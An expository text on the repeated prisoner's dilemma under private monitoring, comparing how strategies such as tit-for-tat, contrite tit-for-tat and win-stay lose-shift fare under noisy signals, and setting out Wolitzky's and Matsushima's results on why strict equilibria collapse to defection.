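# Private monitoring: cooperation when each agent has its own noisy view of what happened

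## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what each player sees

In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and can base their actions on what happened earlier. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even between selfish players, because a player who cheats today risks losing the other's cooperation tomorrow. That threat works only if the other player finds out about the cheating. Under private monitoring, each player sees only its own noisy signal of what the other did. One player may then wrongly conclude that the other cheated, and the other player has no way of knowing about the mistake.

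The problem comes from the study of cartels. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, considered firms that have agreed on a high price but could each earn more by secretly undercutting the others. A firm rarely sees a rival's secret discount. It sees some of its regular customers leave, but every firm loses a few customers in any period for reasons unrelated to price. With ten sellers, a hundred buyers and a 90 per cent chance that a buyer returns to its usual seller, Stigler calculated that a price-cutter could raise its sales by about 5 per cent at the expense of each rival, or about 50 per cent in all, before any single rival had statistical grounds for suspicion. If the nine rivals pooled what they knew, the figure fell to about 29 per cent.

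Later economists simplified this story. In *Topics in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) teaches a version in which each firm sets a price and sees only its own sales, which depend on everyone's prices and on random swings in demand. In *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion*, Awaya and Krishna (2014) likewise interpret Stigler's firms as unable to see their rivals' prices or sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) instead interpret his article as describing a market where prices are hidden but quantities are public. Stigler's own firms fall somewhere between these readings, since they start with their own customer lists and can learn more by pooling information.

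### One round of the game

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the cartel's problem to two players and two actions. The players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the normalised form, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −ℓ, 1 + g |
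| **Player 1 defects** | 1 + g, −ℓ | 0, 0 |

Here g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are positive, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In a single round, two selfish players therefore both defect and each get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) ran this game in a laboratory in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, and we use their parameters, g = ℓ = 5/14 (about 0.36), as a running example. When g and ℓ are equal, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by g and raises the other player's by 1 + g. Here a player gives up 0.36 and the other gains 1.36, which is 3.8 times as much. The temptation to defect is the same whether or not the other player cooperates, which keeps later calculations short.

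### Repetition and equilibrium

The two players now repeat the game with no fixed last round. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. It can also be interpreted as the probability that there is a next round. The running example has δ = 0.9, so the game continues after each round with probability 0.9 and lasts ten rounds on average.

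If a player earns u₁ in the first round, u₂ in the second and so on, its average discounted payoff is

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor (1 − δ) puts the total on the scale of a single round, so cooperating together forever is worth 1.

A strategy is a rule that specifies an action, or a probability of each action, for every history a player might have. Two strategies form an equilibrium if neither player, after any history, could do better by switching strategies while the other keeps its own. If both players always defect, their strategies form an equilibrium for any δ, because neither player gains by cooperating alone.

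Whether they can also cooperate in equilibrium depends on patience. Suppose that each player sees the other's actions perfectly and plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. A player who sticks to the rule gets 1. A player who defects gets 1 + g once and 0 ever after, which averages out at (1 − δ)(1 + g). Cooperation is the better choice if

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

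In the running example, the threshold is 5/19, or about 0.26, and δ = 0.9 is well above it. Defecting yields 0.14, while cooperating yields 1. These two players can therefore easily sustain cooperation under perfect observation, so any difficulty they have later comes from what they can see.

### What enters each player's history

Game theorists distinguish three monitoring structures by the information that a player has at the end of a round.

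Under *perfect monitoring*, each player sees the other's action. Under *public monitoring*, all players see the same signals, which may be wrong. Under *private monitoring*, each player sees only its own signal of the other's action. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, define a player's private history as the list of its own past actions and signals, and a strategy under private monitoring can depend only on that list.

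In the running example, a signal is either good, indicating cooperation, or bad, indicating defection. Each signal is wrong with probability ε = 0.1. Suppose that in one round both players cooperate, and the signal about player 1 is right but the signal about player 2 is wrong.

| Monitoring | What player 1 has on record | What player 2 has on record |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | I cooperated; the other cooperated | I cooperated; the other cooperated |
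| Public | I cooperated; good signal about me, bad signal about the other | I cooperated; bad signal about me, good signal about the other |
| Private | I cooperated; bad signal about the other | I cooperated; good signal about the other |

In the public case, noise has misled player 1 about what player 2 did, but player 2 can see the mistaken signal too. If the two have settled on a rule such as "a bad signal about either of us means two rounds of defection", both know that the rule now applies and when it ends. In the private case, player 2 has seen no sign of defection and has no reason to expect player 1 to defect. Only player 1 has evidence of a defection, and it cannot check that evidence, which is false.

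Public monitoring does not always provide a separate signal about each player. In an example from Cavounidis and colleagues, two firms can each hold back output, and both see a single market price. The price is high with probability 0.9 if both hold back, 0.8 if only one does and 0.1 if neither does. Because both firms see the price, they agree on when something has gone wrong, but they cannot tell from a low price which of them caused it, so any punishment has to hurt both. A shared record can therefore be a poor one, but it lets the players act on the same information.

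A player that saw its exact payoff from the table above could work out what the other had done, and the noise in the signal would be irrelevant. Aoyagi and colleagues prevented this by making each payoff depend only on the player's own action and the signal it received. A subject who cooperated earned 46 points with a good signal and 8 with a bad one; a subject who defected earned 54 or 16 respectively. Averaged over the noise, two cooperators get 42.2 points each and two defectors 19.8, and rescaling these averages gives the normalised table. A false bad signal therefore lowers its receiver's payoff even though the other player cooperated.

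### Errors of perception and errors of implementation

The errors so far have been perception errors, in which a player acts as intended but an observer misperceives the action. In an implementation error, a player means to cooperate but defects. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a study of how people help those with good reputations, gives lack of resources as one cause of implementation errors. In its model, an implementation error lowers the rate at which players actually cooperate, while a perception error changes how observers judge an action.

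*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment in which the computer flipped each intended move with a known probability, one in eight in the main treatments. It told players when it had flipped their own move, but showed the partner only the resulting move. Monitoring was therefore public, however noisy the moves, because both players had the same list of moves. The partner did not know only whether a defection had been deliberate. A player whose move the computer has flipped also knows that retaliation may be coming and why, unlike a player under private monitoring whose cooperation the other has misread.

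A remedy for one kind of error may therefore fail against the other. For example, *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) derives an error-correcting strategy for players who make implementation errors but perceive their payoffs correctly, and then treats perception error as a separate problem. The running example has only perception errors.

### Whether the two signals go wrong together

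The error rate does not settle how often the players disagree. That depends also on how the two signals are related.

Signals are conditionally independent if, once the actions are given, one player's signal carries no information about the other's. In symbols,

Pr(signal 1, signal 2 | actions) = Pr(signal 1 | actions) × Pr(signal 2 | actions).

In the running example, the two players' signals are independent when both cooperate. Both signals are good in 81 per cent of such rounds, exactly one is bad in 18 per cent, and both are bad in 1 per cent. The chance that two steady cooperators get through ten rounds without a single bad signal is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12 per cent. A player who receives a bad signal but is sure that both cooperated should still believe there is a 90 per cent chance that the other's signal was good.

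Suppose instead that the errors tend to occur together. Each player still gets a bad signal in 10 per cent of cooperative rounds, but both get one in 9 per cent, and each gets one alone in only 1 per cent. The signals are as inaccurate as before, but a player with a bad signal can now be 90 per cent sure that the other has one too, and the players see different things in 2 per cent of rounds rather than 18. With even higher correlation, the result is almost-public monitoring, in which private signals nearly always match. Two managers who each receive a slightly garbled copy of the same market report are in roughly this position.

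Wolitzky treats almost-public and conditionally independent signals as opposite extremes. Theorists disagree about how typical independence is. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) describes it as a representative structure, whereas Cavounidis and colleagues concede that it is special, in that almost any small change to how signals arise would break it. Independence is still the natural starting point, because neither player can use its own signal to guess the other's.

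### Strategies, leniency and forgiveness

With noisy signals, a strategy has to respond to what a player saw, since what the other player did is unknown. Three strategies recur throughout the literature:

- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the last signal, cooperating after a good one and defecting after a bad one.
- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the first bad signal and then defects forever. (Under public monitoring, a bad signal about either player sets it off.)
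- *Generous tit-for-tat* cooperates with a higher probability after a good signal than after a bad one, but does not punish every bad signal. It might let one in three pass, choosing at random.

Strategies can be soft in two ways. A *lenient* strategy does not always defect after a single bad signal, and a *forgiving* strategy returns to cooperation after it has punished. A strategy can have either property without the other. Two more rules from the experiment of Fudenberg and colleagues are both lenient, but only the first is forgiving. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two bad signals in a row, while a lenient version of grim trigger waits for two or three bad signals and then defects permanently.

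| Strategy | Response to one bad signal | After punishing | Lenient | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Defects | Cooperates again after a good signal | No | Yes |
| Grim trigger | Defects | Never cooperates again | No | No |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Defects with some probability | Cooperates again | Yes | Yes |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Cooperates | Cooperates again after a good signal | Yes | Yes |
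| Lenient grim trigger | Cooperates | Never cooperates again | Yes | No |

A player using generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates at random after a signal that the other player defected, so she needs to remember only the last signal, while a player using tit-for-two-tats defects only after two such signals in a row and has to remember the last two.

With perfect monitoring, leniency and forgiveness make no difference to two players who both cooperate, because neither ever sees a defection. Noise makes them matter, even when both players see the same signals. In the running example under public monitoring, it is still an equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger, but each round has a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one bad signal, and the first bad signal ends cooperation permanently. Aoyagi and colleagues put the players' average payoff at 0.369, compared with 1 without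 noise, so they lose nearly two thirds of the value of cooperating even though neither has cheated.

Noise alone causes that loss. The two players still see the same signals, so they stop cooperating in the same round. When signals are private, the first false one usually makes only one player defect, while the other keeps cooperating.

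## What one misperceived move does to later rounds

In the running example, at least one of two cooperators receives a false bad signal about once every five rounds. In 18 out of 19 of these cases, only one of them does, with probability 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.18 per round. Their records conflict even when both receive one, because each remembers cooperating while the other defected.

The effect of a misperceived move on later rounds depends on the players' strategies. We assume for now that players follow their strategies mechanically and treat every signal as accurate. They may not want to do this, because a player who is sure of the other's cooperation has reason to ignore a bad signal.

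### Tit-for-tat after one false signal

In the table below, both players use tit-for-tat, and player 1 misreads player 2's cooperation in round 2. Every other signal is correct.

| Round | Player 1 does and sees | Player 1 believes | Player 2 does and sees | Player 2 believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, good signal | We both cooperated | C, good signal | We both cooperated |
| 2 | C, bad signal (false) | The other cheated me | C, good signal | We both cooperated |
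| 3 | D, good signal | I punished the other | C, bad signal | The other cheated me |
| 4 | C, bad signal | The other cheated me again | D, good signal | I punished the other |
| 5 | D, good signal | I punished the other again | C, bad signal | The other cheated me again |

After round 2 both players see each other's moves correctly, so each retaliates against real defections. Player 1 defects in round 3, and player 2 responds by defecting in round 4. Player 1 believes player 2 defected first, in round 2, while player 2 believes player 1 did, in round 3. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, call this endless alternation a "death spiral".

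An implementation error sets off the same alternation. Herrera and Kydd (2023) give an example in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a study of how states with conflicting accounts of the past can return to cooperation. Player 2 defects by accident in round 2, and from round 3 onwards the two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. Both players know who defected first, but this doesn't affect their moves because a tit-for-tat player responds only to the other's last move.

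Only a further error can stop the alternation. Take a round in which player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. With ε = 0.1, there are four possibilities:

- Both signals are right (81 per cent). The players swap roles, and player 2 defects next.
- Both signals are wrong (1 per cent). Each player repeats its move, so player 1 defects alone again.
- Only player 2's signal is wrong (9 per cent). Player 2 mistakes the defection for cooperation, and both players cooperate next.
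- Only player 1's signal is wrong (9 per cent). Player 1 mistakes the cooperation for defection, and both players defect next.

The alternation therefore ends with probability 0.18 in each round and lasts about 5.6 rounds on average. Half the time it ends in mutual defection. Both players then keep defecting until one of them mistakes a defection for cooperation, which takes 5.3 rounds on average and usually starts a new alternation.

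### Why tit-for-tat players end up cooperating half the time

Let x be the probability that a player cooperates in the current round. It is the same for both players, since both start by cooperating and both face the same error rate. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the next round if the other player cooperated and the signal is right, or if the other defected and the signal is wrong. The probability of cooperation in the next round is therefore

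x′ = (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x) = ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

It stops changing when x = ε + (1 − 2ε)x, which simplifies to 2εx = ε, or x = 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 from both sides of the first equation gives

x′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(x − 1/2).

The gap between the probability of cooperation and one half therefore shrinks by the same proportion every round, for any ε above 0 and below 1. With ε = 0.1, the probability is 1 in the first round, then 0.9, 0.82 and 0.76 in the next three, and 0.57 by round 10.

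More accurate signals make no difference to where the players end up, because they make breakdowns in cooperation rarer but also longer, in roughly equal measure. With ε = 0.01, mutual cooperation lasts about 50 rounds before someone receives a false signal, compared with about five when ε = 0.1. But an alternation also lasts about 50 rounds when ε = 0.01, because the players need another error to get out of it.

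In the long run, the players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four combinations of moves. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, therefore give the average payoff of two error-prone tit-for-tat players as (R + S + T + P)/4, where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating with a defector, T for defecting on a cooperator and P for mutual defection. In the running example, the average is 1/2.

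That figure describes very long games. Accuracy does matter in shorter games, because the players start from mutual cooperation and take time to lose it. With δ = 0.9, the average discounted payoff is 0.68 when ε = 0.1 and 0.92 when ε = 0.01.

Correlated errors do not raise the long-run cooperation rate either. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, model private signals in which an error can affect one player alone or both at once. In the correlated case described earlier, both signals are wrong in 9 per cent of rounds and only one is wrong in 2 per cent, whatever the players do. An error by one player alone rarely starts an alternation, but only such an error can end one, so each alternation lasts 50 rounds on average. Joint errors also take the players straight from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The cooperation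 rate is again one half.

The result depends on errors going in both directions. Herrera and Kydd assume that players sometimes mistake cooperation for defection but never the reverse, so two tit-for-tat players cannot return to mutual cooperation after a mistake. If the chance of such a mistake is 10 per cent, an alternation lasts ten rounds on average and always ends in permanent mutual defection. Herrera and Kydd note that Axelrod, whose computer tournaments made tit-for-tat famous, ran one with misperception in 1984 and that tit-for-tat won again. The errors in that tournament were symmetrical, so some of them ended the retaliation that others had started.

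### Forgiveness from a shared record

With public signals, the players can agree on whom to punish and when the punishment starts and ends, even if the signal that triggered it was wrong. Take the rule mentioned earlier, under which a bad signal about either player starts two rounds of mutual defection. Both players then cooperate again, whatever signals they saw in the meantime, so neither treats the other's defection during the punishment as a new offence. Every punishment in this example is a mistake. With ε = 0.1, each cooperative round has a 19 per cent chance of triggering one, so the players cooperate for 5.3 rounds on average before defecting for two. They cooperate in about 72 per cent of rounds overall.

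Now suppose each player applies the same rule to its own private signals. Only player 1 sees a bad signal in round 2, so it defects in rounds 3 and 4. Player 2 sees the round 3 defection and defects in rounds 4 and 5. In round 5 player 1 has finished its punishment and cooperates, but player 2 is still punishing, so player 1 starts a new punishment in round 6.

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
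|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | C (false bad signal) | D | D | C | D | D | C |
| **Player 2** | C | C | D | D | C | D | D |

Unless another error occurs, the two players never again cooperate in the same round. With further errors, the long-run cooperation rate is about 45 per cent, slightly lower than under tit-for-tat. The punishment was limited to two rounds to contain the damage, but the players now start counting those rounds at different times.

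The general theory also depends on shared signals. Kayaba and colleagues observe that the standard proofs that patient players can cooperate despite noisy public signals relied crucially on all players seeing the same signals.

### Contrite tit-for-tat

A fixed punishment makes both players defect, whoever caused it. With a separate signal about each player, they can instead punish only the one at fault. In *contrite tit-for-tat*, which Boerlijst and colleagues credit to a 1986 book by Robert Sugden, each player has a *standing*, either good or bad, and both begin in good standing. The rules for updating it are as follows:

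- A player who cooperates is in good standing.
- A player who defects stays in good standing if it was in good standing and the other was in bad standing. Such a defection counts as a justified punishment.
- A player who defects in any other circumstances is in bad standing.

A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. Otherwise it cooperates.

Suppose player 2 defects by accident in round 2 and both players see it, which puts player 2 in bad standing. In round 3 player 1 defects, as the rules allow, and player 2 cooperates, which restores its good standing. Both players are now in good standing, so both cooperate in round 4. An ordinary tit-for-tat player would have retaliated in round 4 against player 1's defection, but a contrite player accepts it as punishment.

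Remembering a limited number of past moves cannot replace keeping track of standing. If two players have been defecting in turn for a long time, only the one who started is in the wrong, but Boerlijst and colleagues point out that a player who remembers just the last few rounds cannot tell who started.

The method also works for perception errors if the signals are public and both players work out the standings from them. Suppose that player 2 cooperates but the public signal about it is bad. Player 2 knows it did nothing wrong, but it can see from the shared record that it is in bad standing, so it cooperates while player 1 punishes it, usually for one round. With ε = 0.1, two players in equal standing fall into unequal standing with probability 0.18 a round. They return to equal standing with probability 0.9 a round, as soon as the signal correctly shows the punished player cooperating.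 They therefore spend one round in six on punishment. Only one of them defects in those rounds, so the long-run cooperation rate is 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

Research on implementation errors strongly supports contrition. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd (1989) found that a strategy without random choices can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rival can spread through a population that uses it. This holds if mistakes are always possible and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Earlier work had shown that no strategy without random choices is stable when players never make mistakes. A modified version of tit-for-tat meets Boyd's best-response condition, and Herrera and Kydd cite his result as evidence that contrite tit-for-tat is stable. Unconditional defection also meets the condition,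 so stability alone does not explain why cooperation would become established.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared strategies for players who make implementation errors. It found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective at restoring cooperation against players who had. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations that each began with a population of constant defectors, a strong temptation to defect and a small rate of implementation error. Contrite tit-for-tat or a close variant took over in 79 of them.

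All of these results concern mistaken moves that both players can see.

### Contrition when only one player sees an offence

With private signals, each player has to work out both players' standings from its own history. In the earlier case, both players cooperate in round 2, but only player 1 sees a bad signal.

| Round | Player 1 does | Standings afterwards, according to player 1 | Player 2 does | Standings afterwards, according to player 2 |
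|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | I am good, the other is bad | C | Both good |
| 3 | D | Both good | C | I am good, the other is bad |
| 4 | C | I am good, the other is bad | D | Both good |
| 5 | D | Both good | C | I am good, the other is bad |

Player 2 cannot accept a punishment for round 2, because it does not know that player 1 thinks it defected. When player 1 defects in round 3, player 2 sees an unprovoked attack and responds with what it considers a justified punishment. Player 1 already considered the matter settled, so it takes that punishment for a new offence. The players are back to the alternating defections of tit-for-tat, and each thinks it has been in good standing throughout.

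With private signals, contrite players who make no implementation errors act exactly like tit-for-tat players. They defect only to punish, so they never consider themselves in bad standing and never have reason to show contrition. They cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. Their long-run cooperation rate falls from 92 per cent with shared signals to 50 per cent with private ones, even though the signals are equally accurate.

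Herrera and Kydd give the example of a government that is fighting a civil war and suspects a neighbouring state of arming the rebels. The government cannot observe the aid directly, so it judges by the number of attacks. If the rebels get their weapons elsewhere, the neighbour knows it has done nothing and will regard any retaliation as aggression. A rule under which the guilty party makes amends cannot help these two governments, because neither considers itself guilty.

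Other strategies that use standing have the same problem. Boerlijst and colleagues also examine *Remorse*, under which a player cooperates only if it was in bad standing or both players cooperated in the last round. One misperceived move leads two Remorse players into a longer cycle with an average payoff of (T + S + 2P)/4. In the running example, this average is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for contrite tit-for-tat after the same error.

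Herrera and Kydd tested contrition in a computer tournament with both implementation and perception errors. Mutual cooperation paid 5 points a round and mutual defection paid 2. With a 10 per cent chance of each kind of error, two contrite players averaged only 2.17 points, barely more than they would have earned by always defecting. The tournament does not show how much of the loss came from each kind of error. But contrite tit-for-tat had done very well in earlier tournaments with only implementation errors, so misperception is the likely cause. *Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors* (2014) provides similar evidence from simulations of evolving automata, which are simple rule-following machines with a few internal states. Perception errors reduced the automata's fitness more than implementation errors did. Once the error rate passed a threshold, the populations converged on constant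 defection.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Two players can also return to cooperating without settling who was at fault. Under *win-stay, lose-shift*, also called Pavlov, a player repeats its last move if the result was good (R or T) and switches if it was bad (S or P). It therefore cooperates if its last move matches its signal of the other player's last move, and defects if they differ.

| Round | Player 1 does and sees | Player 2 does and sees |
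|---|---|---|
| 2 | C, bad signal (false): shift | C, good signal: stay |
| 3 | D, good signal: stay | C, bad signal: shift |
| 4 | D, bad signal: shift | D, bad signal: shift |
| 5 | C, good signal: stay | C, good signal: stay |

The false signal disturbs rounds 3 and 4, and by round 5 both players are cooperating again. This recovery depends on player 1's second defection. Under win-stay, lose-shift, player 1 defects again in round 4 because defecting earned a high payoff in round 3. Player 2 also defects in round 4, so both get a low payoff and switch back to cooperating. A tit-for-tat player would have returned to cooperating in round 4, just as player 2 began to retaliate.

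One of Herrera and Kydd's strategies, *Cooperate After Mutual Punishment*, shows why the second defection is needed. A player using it also returns to cooperation after a round of mutual defection, but cooperates after successfully exploiting the other player too. Two such players therefore immediately begin the usual alternation after a false signal, and without another error they never reach the round of mutual defection that would restore cooperation.

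Further errors can interrupt the recovery, but they do much less damage under win-stay, lose-shift than under tit-for-tat. When errors are rare, each false signal causes three defections, one in the first round and two in the second, so the long-run cooperation rate is about 1 − 3ε. The rate is 97 per cent when ε = 0.01 and 76 per cent when ε = 0.1, so greater accuracy helps two players who use this strategy even in a very long game.

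The following table gives long-run cooperation rates in the running example, with ε = 0.1. The last column shows how often a player with private signals cooperates with someone who always defects.

| Strategy | Both use it, public signals | Both use it, private signals | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Two-round punishment | 72% | 45% | 36% |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 92% | 50% | 10% |
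| Win-stay, lose-shift | 76% | 76% | 50% |

A player using tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift needs only its own last move and its signal about the other player. Whether the other player can see that signal makes no difference, so the rates are the same with public and private signals. Only the two strategies that require the players to coordinate a punishment do better with public signals.

The last column shows the weakness of win-stay, lose-shift. Against a constant defector, a player using it gets a bad result whether it cooperates or defects, so it keeps switching and the defector exploits it every other round. In the running example, the defector averages about 0.68 a round, compared with 0.14 against a tit-for-tat player. Two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 0.76 each, so a defector does almost as well against one as another win-stay, lose-shift player would.

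The success of win-stay, lose-shift depends on the other strategies in the population. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported that it did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations with a wide mix of strategies. Boerlijst and colleagues add that it does very poorly when invading a population of defectors, where tit-for-tat and its contrite version do much better. Some other strategy has to make the population more cooperative before win-stay, lose-shift can spread.

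Boerlijst and colleagues reduce the weakness with a variant called *Prudent Pavlov*, in which a player resumes cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. After a single misperceived move, two such players have three disturbed rounds before they cooperate again, one more than under win-stay, lose-shift. In exchange, a constant defector can exploit them only every third round. Each player must label its own defections to tell whether the first round of mutual defection has already passed. But it never has to judge the other's standing, so a private error can't make the two disagree about standing.

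## Why a player who expects cooperation ignores a bad signal

Selfish players follow a strategy only if every step of it pays. Under private monitoring, the step that stops paying is punishment.

Under the earlier rule, players defect for two rounds after a bad signal. If the signal is public, each player knows the other is about to defect. Cooperating with a defector only costs a player money, so both defect willingly.

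Now suppose that the signals are private, both players cooperate, and player 1 gets a bad signal. Player 1 expects player 2 to follow the rule, so it knows that player 2 cooperated and that the signal is noise. Player 2 has probably received a good signal and is about to cooperate again. If player 1 defects, it gains 0.36 in that round, but player 2 will probably see the defection and defect for two rounds. Each of those rounds lowers player 1's payoff by 1.36, so player 1 does better to ignore the signal.

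Player 2 can work out that player 1 will ignore bad signals. Player 2 can then defect without being punished, so it has no reason to cooperate. Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that players cannot, in equilibrium, both cooperate with certainty and follow a strategy of defecting after a single bad signal.

### A game of two periods

Wolitzky teaches the argument with a game that lasts only two periods. In period 1 the players face a prisoner's dilemma.

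| Period 1 | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In period 2 each player chooses G or B, and both do better if they choose the same.

| Period 2 | Player 2 chooses G | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses G** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Period 2 stands for the rest of a long relationship, which can continue on good terms (G) or bad terms (B). If a player expects the other to choose B, its best choice is also B, so the players can credibly threaten each other with B. Each player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the two periods.

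With perfect monitoring, the players can agree to cooperate at first, then choose G if both cooperated and B if either defected. A player who cooperates gets 2 + 3 = 5, and a player who defects gets 3 + 1 = 4, so both cooperate.

The agreement also holds when public signals are noisy. Suppose there is one signal about each player, each signal is wrong with probability 0.1, and the players choose G only if both signals are good. Two cooperators see two good signals 81 per cent of the time and get 4.62 on average. If one defects, both signals are good only 9 per cent of the time, and the defector gets 4.18 on average.

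Now suppose each player sees only a signal about the other, with independent errors, and the agreement is to choose G after a good signal and B after a bad one. (Wolitzky's signals show whether both players cooperated, but the argument is the same.) Player 1 cooperates and gets a bad signal. Player 1 knows that player 2 also cooperated, and there is a 90 per cent chance that player 2 has a good signal and will choose G. Choosing G gives player 1 an average payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while choosing B gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Player 1 therefore chooses G, although the agreement calls for B.

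Player 2 reasons the same way, so both choose G whatever they see. A player who defects in period 1 then gets 3 + 3 = 6 instead of 5.

### Why every strict equilibrium starts with defection

Wolitzky proves that no other agreement avoids the problem, even one in which only player 1 punishes, as long as the equilibrium is *strict*. In a strict equilibrium, a player would do worse by choosing any other action at any point that the game can reach. This excludes randomising, because a player will randomise only between actions that give the same expected payoff.

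The theorem holds for conditionally independent signals when good and bad signals can both occur. In any strict equilibrium, both players defect in period 1. The proof has four steps:

1. Neither player randomises, so each knows what the other did in period 1 before it looks at its signal.
2. Player 2's choice in period 2 can depend only on its own earlier action, which player 1 knows, and on its own signal. Because the signals are independent, player 1's signal carries no information about player 2's. Player 1 therefore expects player 2 to choose G with the same probability, x, whether its own signal is good or bad.
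3. Choosing G pays player 1 an average of 3x, and choosing B pays 1 − x. G is better if x is above 1/4, and B is better if x is below 1/4. A strict equilibrium rules out a tie, so player 1 makes the same choice after either signal.
4. The same holds for player 2, so neither player's action in period 1 affects what the other does in period 2. Defecting in period 1 earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect.

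The proof does not depend on the size of ε, so a signal that is wrong once in a million times leads to the same result as one that is wrong once in ten. In a strict equilibrium, the two players can get at most 0 + 3 = 3 each, by defecting and then choosing G. With perfect monitoring, they get 5 each.

### The jump between no noise and very little

With independent private signals, the payoff in the best strict equilibrium drops from 5 to 3 as soon as the noise ε is above zero, and it stays at 3. The players' loss would shrink to zero as ε does if the signals were public.

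The reason lies in how a player interprets a bad signal. Let d be the probability, before player 1 sees its signal, that player 2 defected. By Bayes' rule, the probability that player 2 defected, given a bad signal, is

d(1 − ε) / [d(1 − ε) + (1 − d)ε].

In an equilibrium where player 2 certainly cooperates, d is zero, so the whole expression is zero for any ε above zero. Player 1 therefore attributes a bad signal to an error, however rare errors are. When ε is exactly zero, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. A bad signal can then come only from a defection, so player 1 must conclude that player 2 defected.

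If a player has even a little doubt about the other, a bad signal can change their belief a great deal. If player 1 thinks player 2 has a 1 per cent chance of having defected, and the signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a bad signal raises the probability of a defection to 50 per cent. Players who sometimes defect therefore give each other a reason to take bad signals seriously.

In *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, Bhaskar and van Damme (1997) study this effect with two traders, one of whom supplies lychees and the other mangoes. Each can send good or poor fruit, and good fruit sometimes spoils on the way. A trader who receives bad fruit cannot tell whether the other sent it that way, and the sender does not know what arrived. The traders deal with each other twice, and each can refuse to trade, which gives them a way to punish in the second round.

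The result is the same in this model, even though errors go in only one direction because poor fruit never improves in transit. If both traders are certain to send good fruit in the first round, a trader who receives bad fruit blames the journey and goes on trading, so neither has a reason to pay for good fruit.

Bhaskar and van Damme find an equilibrium in which the traders randomise and send good fruit some of the time. It requires a real risk of defection, which keeps the traders well short of full cooperation however rare spoilage becomes. They can get close to full cooperation if they both see some irrelevant random event, such as a public coin toss, after the first round. They can then agree to overlook bad fruit on some outcomes of the toss, which makes the punishment less severe.

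### Matsushima's impossibility result

*On the theory of repeated games with private information* (Matsushima, 1991) extends the two-period argument to games without a last round, which matter because cooperation usually depends on a long future. It gives an example in which players can observe each other almost perfectly, yet the only reasonable equilibrium without randomising is to repeat the equilibrium of the one-round game forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players always defect.

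In Wolitzky's statement of the general theorem, the assumptions are as follows:

- The signals are conditionally independent, and every signal can occur whatever the players do.
- The one-round game has a single equilibrium, and the players do not randomise in it.
- The players do not randomise in the repeated game either.
- The players do not respond to irrelevant information. If two private histories leave a player with the same beliefs about the other's private history, the player continues in the same way after both.

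The proof goes through the rounds in order. In round 1 each player knows what the other will do, so its signal cannot change its beliefs about what the other has done or seen. The last assumption then implies that it ignores the signal. Nothing a player does in round 1 therefore affects the other's later behaviour, so both defect, which gives each the highest payoff in that round. Neither player has learned anything that it will act on, so round 2 is in effect a new first round and the same argument applies.

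This proof works for any discount factor. Under Matsushima's assumptions, the players in the running example cannot cooperate even at δ = 0.999.

### Which assumptions matter

The assumption that the one-round game has only one equilibrium matters least. Bhaskar and van Damme's trading game has several equilibria, and they argue that players who do not randomise must still play one of them in each round. This holds for any finite number of rounds if the signals are independent, every signal can occur, and no payoffs tie by coincidence. The players cannot choose between the equilibria according to their signals, as a punishment would require.

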